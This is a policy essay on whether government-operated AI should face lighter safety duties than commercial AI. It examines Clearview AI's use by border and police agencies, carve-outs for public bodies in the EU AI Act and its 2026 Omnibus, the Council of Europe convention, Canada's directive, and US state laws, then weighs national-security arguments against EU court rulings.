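# Should government-operated AI face weaker safety obligations than commercial AI?

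## What the question means and the argument for lighter duties

Governments use artificial intelligence to screen travellers, search for suspects, look for benefit fraud and decide who gets public services. AI laws often treat these uses more leniently than similar uses by companies. Some exempt public bodies altogether, while others give them more time to comply, more secrecy or the power to waive the rules. The dispute over this leniency is partly about harm, since errors and misuse can hurt people whoever runs the system, and partly about who checks a government that runs its own AI.

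Clearview AI, a New York company, sells a face-matching service. A user uploads a photograph, and the software returns matching pictures that the company copied from websites and social media. In 2020 BuzzFeed News reviewed the company's internal logs and found that Macy's, a US department store chain and paying customer, had run more than 6,000 searches. Staff at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had run almost 7,500 from nearly 280 accounts without paying. CBP said that its biometric entry and exit checks did not use the service. Macy's and CBP had the same software, but a false match at a border can harm a person much more than one in a shop.

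The law now treats government and private customers differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a private entity to tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face, and to get their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. State and local agencies do not count as private entities, so these duties do not apply to them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under this law and settled in May 2022. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*, the company may no longer give most private firms and individuals access to its face database anywhere in the United States. State and local bodies in Illinois lost access for five years. Clearview can still contract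 with the federal government, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of AI lawsuits. In February 2026 CBP posted a one-year contract for 15 licences and a database that had grown to more than 60 billion images, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*.

### Who builds and who uses

An AI system is government-operated if a public body uses it, or has someone else use it on its behalf, no matter who built it. A system is commercial if a private firm sells it or uses it for its own purposes. The categories overlap when a firm sells a system to an agency, so it helps to separate the builder from the user. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this with two terms, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or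 into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Clearview is a provider, while Macy's and CBP are deployers. A public authority can be either, and an agency that builds a system for its own use is both.

The distinction matters because a law can excuse only the deployer and still require the vendor to test and document its product. If the law excludes the system itself, nobody has those duties.

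A safety obligation is a binding duty to test, document, secure, monitor, disclose or stop an AI system to prevent harm. A carve-out is any provision that exempts public bodies from such a duty, weakens it for them, requires less public disclosure from them, or reduces their penalty for breaching it.

Suppose a company's own staff operate a face-matching system for a police force. This is government-operated AI, because the company acts for the police. The AI Act also counts work done on behalf of a police authority as law enforcement. The main US rule for federal agencies, a 2025 White House memo, similarly covers AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" agencies, according to an unofficial copy, AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In Illinois, the privacy act does not apply to contractors while they work for a state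 or local agency, but the company would lose that exemption when running the same system for a shopping mall.

A state-owned company is harder to classify. A national railway, for example, might use cameras to manage crowds and also employ officers with police powers. What each system does is a better guide than who owns the railway, since the railway sells tickets much as a private operator would. The AI Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes any body that national law entrusts with public powers to prevent or prosecute crime. By that test, the officers' face-matching system is government-operated and the ticket office's demand forecast is commercial.

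Sometimes no institution is clearly responsible for how AI is used. According to the Clearview logs, New York City police officers ran more than 11,000 searches, the most of any organisation listed, although the department had no contract. A department spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that its practices neither authorised nor specifically prohibited such services. Officers who use AI to search for suspects at work are operating it for the government, whether or not their superiors know, and a definition based only on signed contracts would exclude them.

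### Six kinds of carve-out

Carve-outs differ in how much of the duty they leave standing.

- An exclusion from scope puts the system outside the law. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, give the largest EU example: systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.
- An exception to a ban lets public bodies do what the law forbids to others. The EU's new prohibition on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves room for authorities to produce such material in criminal investigations.
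- Secrecy of registration keeps the duty to register a system but hides the entry. Police systems go into a non-public section of the EU's database, with fewer details, as the Policing Project's *Lost in Translation* points out.
- A longer deadline postpones the duty. The Digital Omnibus gives older high-risk systems intended for public authorities until August 2030, whereas new systems in sensitive fields must comply from December 2027. (High-risk is the AI Act's category for uses that carry the heaviest duties short of a ban.)
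- A waiver is an official's decision that a given system need not meet a rule. The 2025 memo, which comes from OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, lets an agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people.
- A lighter penalty, or none, leaves the duty in place with less behind it. The OMB memo tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, but sets no fine for an agency that carries on.

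As the deadline example shows, whether a rule favours the state can depend on which commercial system is used for comparison. The public authority gets more time to comply than a firm with a new system. But an older high-risk system that only private firms use never has to comply unless its design changes significantly, so the authority has a duty that a firm with such a system escapes.

A duty can also be different without being weaker. CBP could hardly ask a suspected smuggler for written consent before searching for their face, but a rule that an officer must first get a warrant, or that an outside inspector must review the search logs, might be equally strong. If nothing replaces consent, the duty is weaker. A substitute is as strong only if it protects people from the same harm about as well and somebody can enforce it.

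Constantino and van der Linden give an example of government AI that may face obligations as strong as those on commercial AI. The AI Act does not cover the Dutch intelligence service's national security work, but a 2017 Dutch statute requires the service to look after data quality and use trustworthy algorithmic models. They accept that these requirements may be much the same as the AI Act's. They are less sure that this holds in countries whose intelligence services have a questionable record.

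### Who checks the state

In the United States, OMB writes the AI rules for federal agencies and can direct agencies to follow them, though it is part of the executive branch. Each large agency has an inspector general, an internal but formally independent auditor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Inspectors general and GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. An inspector general's audit of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, was under way when FedScoop reported on the Clearview contract, and its auditors can publish what they find.

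The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has more power but covers fewer bodies. It supervises the EU's own institutions and can give them orders and fine them. The AI Act also makes it the authority for AI that those institutions use. National police forces and ministries answer to national authorities.

### The argument for lighter duties

Officials tend to give their reasons for lighter duties separately. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

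1. Duties written for firms would damage security and other state functions.
2. Constitutions, courts, elections and audit already restrain the state.
3. Agencies keep the safeguards they set for themselves.
4. Penalties designed for firms do not work on public bodies.

Official texts in both the EU and the US make the claim about damage. The AI Act's preamble justifies the national security exclusion by the "specific nature and operational needs" of that work. OMB's memo allows a waiver where a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or would increase risks to safety or rights overall. For example, a detailed public entry about a border agency's targeting tool might show smugglers what to avoid. The Policing Project, a critic of the EU's secrecy rule, accepts that police must sometimes hide specific details, though it thinks this is rarely necessary.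 If the premise is true, it justifies relief only from the duty that does the damage, and only for the function that is harmed. The need to keep an entry out of a public register doesn't justify skipping accuracy testing, because a false match sends border officers after the wrong person. The premise also gives little reason to lighten duties for an office that handles housing benefit, unless someone can show what the duty would disrupt there.

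The appeal to existing restraints also has official backing, since the same preamble cites the national rules that already govern security work. But firms face courts too, as Clearview did in Illinois, so the premise has to rest on restraints that apply especially to the state, namely constitutional rights, elections, and auditors who report to a legislature. If these work, a legislature can drop AI duties that duplicate them, but it would still have to check that each restraint addresses the harm in question. For example, voters can remove a government, but they are unlikely to notice that one office's face-matching tool has a high error rate.

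Agencies' own safeguards are the most testable part of the argument, because audit records can show whether agencies follow them. A self-imposed mandate is a rule that a government sets for its own agencies and mainly polices itself. CBP's public inventory of its AI uses contains one such promise about Clearview: "No enforcement action is taken based solely on the leads generated by this tool". If agencies reliably keep such promises, a legislature gives up little by letting them write their own rules. But this supports moving the duty from statute to internal policy, not weakening it. CBP's promise also covers only the harm of acting on a match without further investigation, and does not address who can search the database or how well it is secured.

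Fines designed for companies may not work well against government agencies. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. A border agency has a budget but no commercial turnover, and it has no shareholders who would be alarmed by a fine. The fine would also take money that taxpayers supplied for border control and return it to a public treasury. These differences support using other penalties, such as an order to stop using the system, published findings, discipline for the officials responsible or a cut in funds, but they don't support weakening the agency's duty to test the system.

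Of the four premises, only the claim about damage to state functions gives a positive reason to lighten a duty. The claims about outside restraints and self-restraint are meant to show that lightening it would do the public little harm. If both fail, a lighter duty gives the government more operational freedom but makes some people less safe, and its defenders have to show, for each function, that the freedom justifies the added risk.

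### Equal duties and stricter duties

Supporters of equal duties focus on the harm AI can cause. The Policing Project argues that a tool is no less prone to error or misuse when a security agency holds it. Constantino and van der Linden want harmonised rules to cover the intelligence services as well. Illinois came close to this position. An earlier bill in its General Assembly would have required both public agencies and private entities to publish a policy for keeping and destroying biometric data, but the final act left out the agencies. In its published findings, the legislature discussed grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias but gave no reason for the change.

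Applying the same rules to government and commercial AI need not burden both equally. Where a law sets stricter requirements for riskier uses, a police force will often have to do more than a shop to comply, because its uses of AI are more dangerous.

Supporters of stricter duties go further, arguing that government operation is itself a reason to impose them. A customer whom Macy's wrongly flags can shop elsewhere, but a traveller whom CBP wrongly flags can be detained and has no other border agency to go to. The US constitution also forbids the government certain practices whatever their purpose. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in early 2026, would apply the strictest form of this position by banning CBP and the immigration enforcement agency ICE from using facial recognition and making them delete the data they had collected.

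However, strict rules for government can leave companies under-regulated. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that people who talk only about government uses of facial recognition are "missing the bigger picture", because companies can abuse it too.

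## Where AI laws exempt the state, and where they ask more of it

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) by default applies the same duties to public bodies and firms that provide or deploy AI. Specific articles then reduce or add to those duties for the state. Most of the lighter treatment is for armies, intelligence services, police and border guards. Public offices that run schools, housing and benefits often have more duties than a company using the same software.

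The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It moved many deadlines but left most of the public-sector provisions unchanged, including the largest exclusion.

### The security exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes systems that an organisation sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The type of organisation makes no difference, according to *Article 2*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army is as exempt as the army. In practice only states and their suppliers have such purposes, so the exclusion works as a public-sector exemption that also covers some firms.

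*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI systems used for both national security and other purposes. Suppose an intelligence service commissions a tool to track foreign agents. The Act does not cover it. If the police then borrow the tool for a robbery investigation, even temporarily, they must make sure it complies. A vendor that sells the tool for both purposes from the start must also comply. The Act does not apply to a tool built for robbery investigations whenever an intelligence service uses it against foreign agents.

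Under the article, using a system for security work is enough to exempt it, although the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such work. A face-matching product with thousands of civilian customers falls outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it, but its vendor still has duties because of the civilian sales.

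The boundary is hardest to draw around terrorism. Under its preamble, the Act covers law enforcement and public security but not national security, and a terrorism investigation can involve all three. The Act does not define national security. It also does not require anyone to register or report a decision to rely on the exclusion, so a regulator may never learn that an agency has treated a system as exempt.

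Article 2(4) contains a smaller exclusion for foreign authorities and international organisations. The Act does not apply to them when they use AI under an agreement to cooperate with the EU or its members on policing or justice. For example, a US agency might run an AI system in a joint drug-trafficking investigation with a European police force. Unlike the exclusion in Article 2(3), this one applies only if the foreign partner provides adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights.

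### How governments negotiated it

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position that added defence and national security and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the military-only version. The final deal excluded all three purposes, as the governments wanted, but restored "exclusively". Without that word, a tool that served both an intelligence service and the police might have fallen outside the law entirely.

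Investigate Europe, a cooperative of journalists, reported in January 2025 on internal records of the governments' talks. By its account, France led a group of member states that wanted more leeway for police and security services, and in November 2022 its representative insisted that security and defence be kept out of the Act under all circumstances. Other governments supported the French position. The records are good evidence of who pressed for the exclusion and how hard, but weaker evidence of whether the operational worries behind it were sound.

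The preamble gives different reasons for the military and national security exemptions. For military and defence systems, it cites the EU treaties and calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, it cites the treaty rule that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, as well as operational needs and existing national rules.

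The treaty argument concerns which legislature may write the rules. It does not support weaker duties, because it is compatible with either a strict national law on AI in the intelligence services or no law at all. The claim about operational needs would support weaker duties if true, and the next section examines it. The preamble does not name any duty in the Act that would have damaged an operation.

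### Police and live face recognition

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices. *Chapter II*, a guide to this part of the law, counts ten prohibitions, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The guide also says that no assessment or documentation can make a banned practice lawful. That is a little misleading for the ban on live face recognition, because police can use the technology if they meet a series of conditions.

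The ban covers "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. A typical system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. Police may use one only where strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- finding victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
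- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, where the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the member state must first have passed a law that permits such use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start without authorisation but must ask for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the AI Act) and the data protection authority.

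Article 5's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. A shopping centre that scans faces for its own purposes doesn't break it, but must satisfy data protection law, which generally forbids processing biometric data to identify people without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. The position of the police should therefore be compared with what it would be if the Act had no such ban. By that measure, the Act restricts them, though much less than the complete ban that the Parliament voted for in 2023 would have.

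Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage for the face of a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, a requirement that private deployers don't face. But police don't need authorisation for a first attempt to identify a potential suspect if it rests on objective facts linked to the crime, and detectives will probably want the software mostly for such first attempts.

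Some exceptions make the duty lighter for the police than for a firm. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can drop that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A second review clearly takes up staff time at a busy border crossing, but it exists to catch false matches.

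Article 50 requires disclosure when people deal with a chatbot or when software reads their emotions, but it also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Disclosure could defeat the purpose of such a system, for example an undercover chatbot that poses as a buyer of stolen goods. The chatbot exception does not cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes.

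### Deployment before approval

A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the EU AI Act's technical requirements, before it goes on the market or into service. Developers do this check themselves for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists. *Article 46* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets a market surveillance authority allow a system into use before the check is complete, on a "duly justified request". The reasons must be exceptional, such as public security, protecting life and health, or protecting key infrastructure. Companies can make such a request too.

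Only law enforcement and civil protection authorities may use a system without prior authorisation, in an urgent case of public security or when there is a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

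If a flood cuts off a town, a civil protection service with a new system for ranking emergency calls can switch it on that night and apply for authorisation the next day. A private ambulance company with the same software would have to apply first. The rule postpones the outside check but keeps the technical requirements, which fits the claim that some duties would obstruct urgent work. Its weakness is that discarding the outputs cannot undo a decision to send an ambulance elsewhere. Article 46 also sets no deadline in hours for the request, unlike the rule on live face recognition.

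### A register the public cannot read

Providers of most high-risk systems in sensitive fields must enter them in an EU database, and public bodies that deploy these systems must also register their use. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go in a non-public section of the database. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see that section.

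The hidden entries are also shorter. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reproduces the list of required information and marks the items that don't apply to these systems. The provider leaves out the description of the system's data and operating logic, the details of any outside certificate, and the instructions for use. The deployer leaves out the summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments, so even officials with access to the secure section see less there than the public can see about a school's exam-grading software.

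Withholding information from the public and giving the regulator only a brief description need separate justifications. The risk of tipping off smugglers is no reason to withhold a system's description from an official cleared to read it. Regulators can demand fuller documents from a police force, but the force doesn't have to provide them unless asked.

The amended text also has a small drafting error. It still requires providers of some police systems to supply the information in point 9 of one list, although the Omnibus deleted that point.

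The registration requirement has no practical effect yet. The Omnibus postponed the first three parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49, which contains the requirement, is in the fifth and has formally applied since August 2026. The postponed parts include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply in December 2027, public deployers presumably have nothing to register.

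### Later deadlines

The 2030 deadline for older public systems predates the Omnibus. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) lists 2 August 2030 among the original Act's dates. The European Union kept the 2030 deadline when it moved the main start date for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so the extra time for older public systems shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

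However, the change let more systems count as old. A welfare office that bought a new fraud-scoring tool in autumn 2027 would have had to comply at once under the original Act, but now has until August 2030. A system's age is measured from the date the first unit of that model went on sale or into service, so an agency could buy another copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, as long as the design hadn't changed.

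Public bodies also have the longest deadline in the Act. Under Article 111(1), AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and police cooperation have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027. That is more than two years after the Act will take full effect, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, puts in 2028.

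The bans in Article 5 are an exception to all of this. Most have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025. The two that the Omnibus added, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026.

### Fines and who enforces

Each member state decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies, under the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page. It can choose the same fines as for firms, a lower cap or none. Two city councils could therefore make the same mistake with the same benefits software on either side of a border, and only one would pay. A company has no comparable chance of a zero rate, because the Act requires fines for firms and sets their upper limits itself. (EU institutions have a separate scale, with much lower maximum fines.)

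If a country chooses not to fine public bodies, its market surveillance authority can still order them to correct a system or stop using it. The amended Act also mentions warnings and non-monetary measures.

With the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council widened the gap in one respect. They made the Commission's AI Office the sole enforcer for many systems built by the same company, or corporate group, as the general-purpose model underneath. They also let the office inspect premises, demand explanations and impose daily penalties. But certain systems that police and border authorities provide themselves stay with national regulators, which also have inspection powers but may have fewer technical staff. When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system during an investigation, the national regulator must assist it.

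### Duties that fall mainly on public bodies

A public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, so must private organisations that provide public services, such as education or housing, and some users in banking and insurance. Other firms are exempt. If a city council and a supermarket chain buy the same software for sorting job applications, only the council has to do the assessment.

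The assessment must explain:

- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page.

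Police forces and border agencies have to do this assessment too. The Act is stricter with them than with most companies, although the public will not see even a summary of their assessments. Nobody has to approve an assessment before the system goes live, so its quality depends on the body that writes it. The European Union's Omnibus reduced the work. A deployer can now refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment it has already done, and the AI Office will supply a questionnaire. This should save effort where the two assessments overlap, but a council could also fill most of the form with privacy material and say little about, for example, wrongly refused benefits.

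Public deployers must record their use of a high-risk system in the register, which private deployers need not do. They also may not use such a system if its provider has failed to register it. This ban gives vendors a strong reason to register their systems, because they would otherwise lose their public customers.

The amended Act also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Its preamble gives the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences that shut some groups out of public services. But the provision explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

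### The Council of Europe and Canada

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires each party to apply its rules to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors' AI, but it can do so either by applying the convention's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which.

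On paper, the convention requires more of governments than of firms. It also has the familiar exclusions, since it does not cover national defence and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The security exclusion rests on the assumption that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Critics can cite that assumption, but the convention creates no court and no fines. Parties report to a conference of the parties, so governments largely supervise one another.

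Canada went further in the same direction in 2019, when the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision must first complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment. This is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, according to how seriously and permanently it could affect people. A system at the lowest level may make decisions on its own, but at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision, and the requirements for outside review and explanation are also stricter.

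The directive does not apply to a bank that automates its loan decisions. Canada's government proposed a law for the private sector, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have excluded federal government institutions, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada had therefore planned to regulate firms by statute and departments by policy. The rules for departments came first and set detailed duties, but the executive imposed them on itself and can rewrite them without asking Parliament.

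### Texas, California and New York

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has several rules that apply only to government. A state or local agency must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Companies have no such general duty under the act, although health care providers must inform patients. The act also forbids government bodies from giving people social scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

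Texas bars government bodies from using AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without consent, but only if the gathering would infringe a right that the person already has under the constitution or other law. Firms have a plainer duty under an older statute, which requires them to inform people and get their consent before capturing a face scan for a commercial purpose. Texas is therefore probably stricter with firms on face scans, although it is stricter with its agencies on disclosure.

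California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with a different danger, catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to a "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million. A government laboratory could exceed the computing threshold, but it would be unlikely to meet the revenue test because it has a budget rather than sales. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, defined a person by listing companies and other nongovernmental organisations. New York's governor signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

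Neither law seems to cover government developers. Even if they did, states could not enforce them against a federal laboratory, because a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress clearly allows it. SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company's safety framework need not address the dangers of lawful federal use of its model. If a national laboratory trained a model as dangerous as a company's, only federal rules could require the laboratory to test it or report an accident.

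### The provisions side by side

The table compares how each instrument treats firms and the state.

| Instrument | Duty | Firms | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 2(3) | All duties under the Act | Exempt for systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Exempt on the same terms |
| EU AI Act, Art. 2(4) | All duties under the Act | No equivalent exemption | Foreign authorities exempt in police and judicial cooperation, if safeguards are adequate |
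| EU AI Act, Art. 5 | No live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Outside this ban unless they act for the police; data protection law applies | Banned, with three exceptions that need national legislation and case-by-case authorisation |
| EU AI Act, Art. 46 | Conformity assessment before use | May ask to start early, but must wait for the answer | Police and civil protection may start first in an emergency |
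| EU AI Act, Art. 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Only providers of public services and some banks and insurers | All public bodies, except for critical infrastructure systems |
| EU AI Act, Art. 49 | Registration of high-risk systems | Providers register; private deployers do not | Deployers register too; police, migration, asylum and border entries are secret and shorter |
| EU AI Act, Art. 99 | Fines | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Each member state decides whether and how much |
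| EU AI Act, Art. 111(2) | Compliance of older high-risk systems | Only after a significant design change | By August 2030 at the latest |
| Council of Europe convention | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each party chooses the method | Bound directly; defence excluded, national security optional |
| Canada's directive | Impact assessment, explanation and human review | Not covered | Federal departments bound by executive policy |
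| Texas AI act | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Health care providers only | All state and local agencies it covers |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models | Large developers | Apparently not covered |

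## Does national security justify lighter duties?

The EU says it exempts national security work from its AI Act partly for operational reasons, though the Act does not identify any duty that would interfere with that work. Defenders of such exclusions can offer arguments about secrecy, speed, expertise and the other laws that security agencies must already follow.

### The argument at its strongest

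A test report on a military AI system lists the conditions in which the system fails. An enemy who learns that a drone-spotting model misses small aircraft in fog knows when to attack. Sometimes even the existence of a tool is worth hiding, and every outsider who handles the paperwork adds to the risk of a leak.

Delay can also lead to deaths. An opponent may change its drones or radio signals within weeks, and an army that needs months of approvals for each software update will always be behind. A company that launches a product late usually just loses money.

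Judges and civilian regulators often lack both the security clearance to see the evidence and the experience to judge it. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reasoned this way in April 2026, when it refused to suspend a Pentagon decision against an AI supplier. The court weighed the supplier's financial loss against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

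Finally, security agencies already have their own rules. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon a soldier uses, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check that new weapons are lawful. Separate statutes govern intelligence services. A general AI law would add a second set of rules, written mainly with banks and employers in mind.

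### Secrecy and urgency

The need for secrecy may justify restricting who can read a test result, but it gives no reason to skip the test. If a system fails in fog, the army needs to know before its enemy does.

The Pentagon already tests commercial models for secret work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this testing for Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. Before each new version goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise this work. The description comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

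Those tests mostly serve the buyer, who wants a model that is secure and does its job. A model could pass them and still endanger other people, for example by collecting information on people an analyst wasn't looking for. Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. Someone refused a bank loan can complain, and a journalist can investigate, but someone on a secret watchlist usually doesn't know they're on it. If outsiders can't find the mistakes, the agency has to look harder for them itself.

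Secrecy is a better reason to relax disclosure duties, such as publishing a register entry or telling a suspect about the system, than to relax testing duties. The AI Act relaxes disclosure for police by hiding their register entries from the public. For the military and intelligence services, it drops both the disclosure and testing duties.

The argument from urgency is weak when the government is buying AI, because buying is often slow. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top secret work, which left plenty of time for accuracy tests. The argument does support an exception for software changes in the middle of a battle, letting the army act first and check by a fixed date.

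The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary could waive that review for urgent military need, but could not waive the check that the weapon was lawful.

### Expertise and other law

At a hearing in May 2026, two appeals judges doubted that they could second-guess the defence secretary on AI. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. They saw this uncertainty as a reason to trust the secretary's decision to drop one supplier, but it is also a reason to test a model more, whoever supplies it.

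Judges are badly placed to decide whether a commander should accept a known error rate in order to act sooner. Other disputes are about ordinary engineering. For example, the Pentagon said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic could. Any competent civilian engineer could have examined whether Anthropic had that access. Where the evidence really is secret, a state can clear the people who examine it, as the United States does for the federal judges who rule on foreign intelligence surveillance.

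The argument that other law already covers government AI holds for only some harms. The 1977 protocol covers weapons and methods of warfare, which may not include software that chooses which intercepted calls an analyst hears. The United States has not joined the protocol, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The law of armed conflict also sets no limits on error rates and doesn't require logs.

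The Dutch intelligence statute requires trustworthy algorithms, but many older intelligence laws focus more on whose communications an agency may collect than on how it may analyse data it already holds or can buy. US agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant. An analyst could once follow only a few people through such records, but AI could follow millions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued to the Pentagon that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

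### Where national security ends

Even if intelligence services need special treatment, someone has to decide which work qualifies. In 2020, the EU Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. The definition includes preventing acts that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism.

But *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) points out that EU law defines public security, which is largely police work, in much the same terms as national security. The Court distinguishes the two by requiring a threat to national security to be more serious and more specific than the general risk of unrest or serious crime, and to be genuine and either present or foreseeable. A company can't apply that test while building the software, though a judge perhaps can after the event.

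Security services also share more and more work with the police. Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to stretch the exclusion to cover border management, and sees a bad precedent in the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that governments used against journalists and politicians.

### Two rulings from the EU Court of Justice

The Court's definition comes from one of two cases it decided on 6 October 2020. In *Privacy International*, a British campaign group challenged a law that let ministers order phone and internet companies to send bulk communications records to the intelligence services. In *La Quadrature du Net*, French and Belgian groups challenged laws that made companies store records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. Several governments argued that the EU's privacy directive for communications didn't apply because these were national security measures.

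The Court held that the directive applied, because the laws placed duties on private companies. If a state intercepts calls with its own staff and equipment, the directive does not apply. If the state makes a company keep or hand over data, EU law governs what the company does and so limits what the state may demand.

The Court then allowed governments facing a serious threat to national security to order companies to keep everyone's records. The order must be for a limited period, which can be renewed, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

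The Court also ruled on a French scheme in which software searched communications data for signs of terrorism. The search criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the authorities had to re-examine them regularly. A person had to check each match before the state took action against anyone. These requirements are effectively safety obligations, and the Court did not think counter-terrorism work made them impossible.

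The time limit has turned out to be weak, so an emergency exception needs a reviewer who is willing to end it. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat justified general data retention, as long as the government kept the threat under review. The prime minister issued a one-year order that October and further ones in 2022 and 2023.

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act does not apply the Court's distinction. Article 2(3) exempts private suppliers as well as the state, which arguably conflicts with case law that ranks above the Act.

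The claim is plausible but far from certain. The Court was interpreting a directive that already regulated communications companies. The EU did not have to regulate AI at all, so it may have been free to leave security systems out of a new law. The Court had not ruled on the point when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024.

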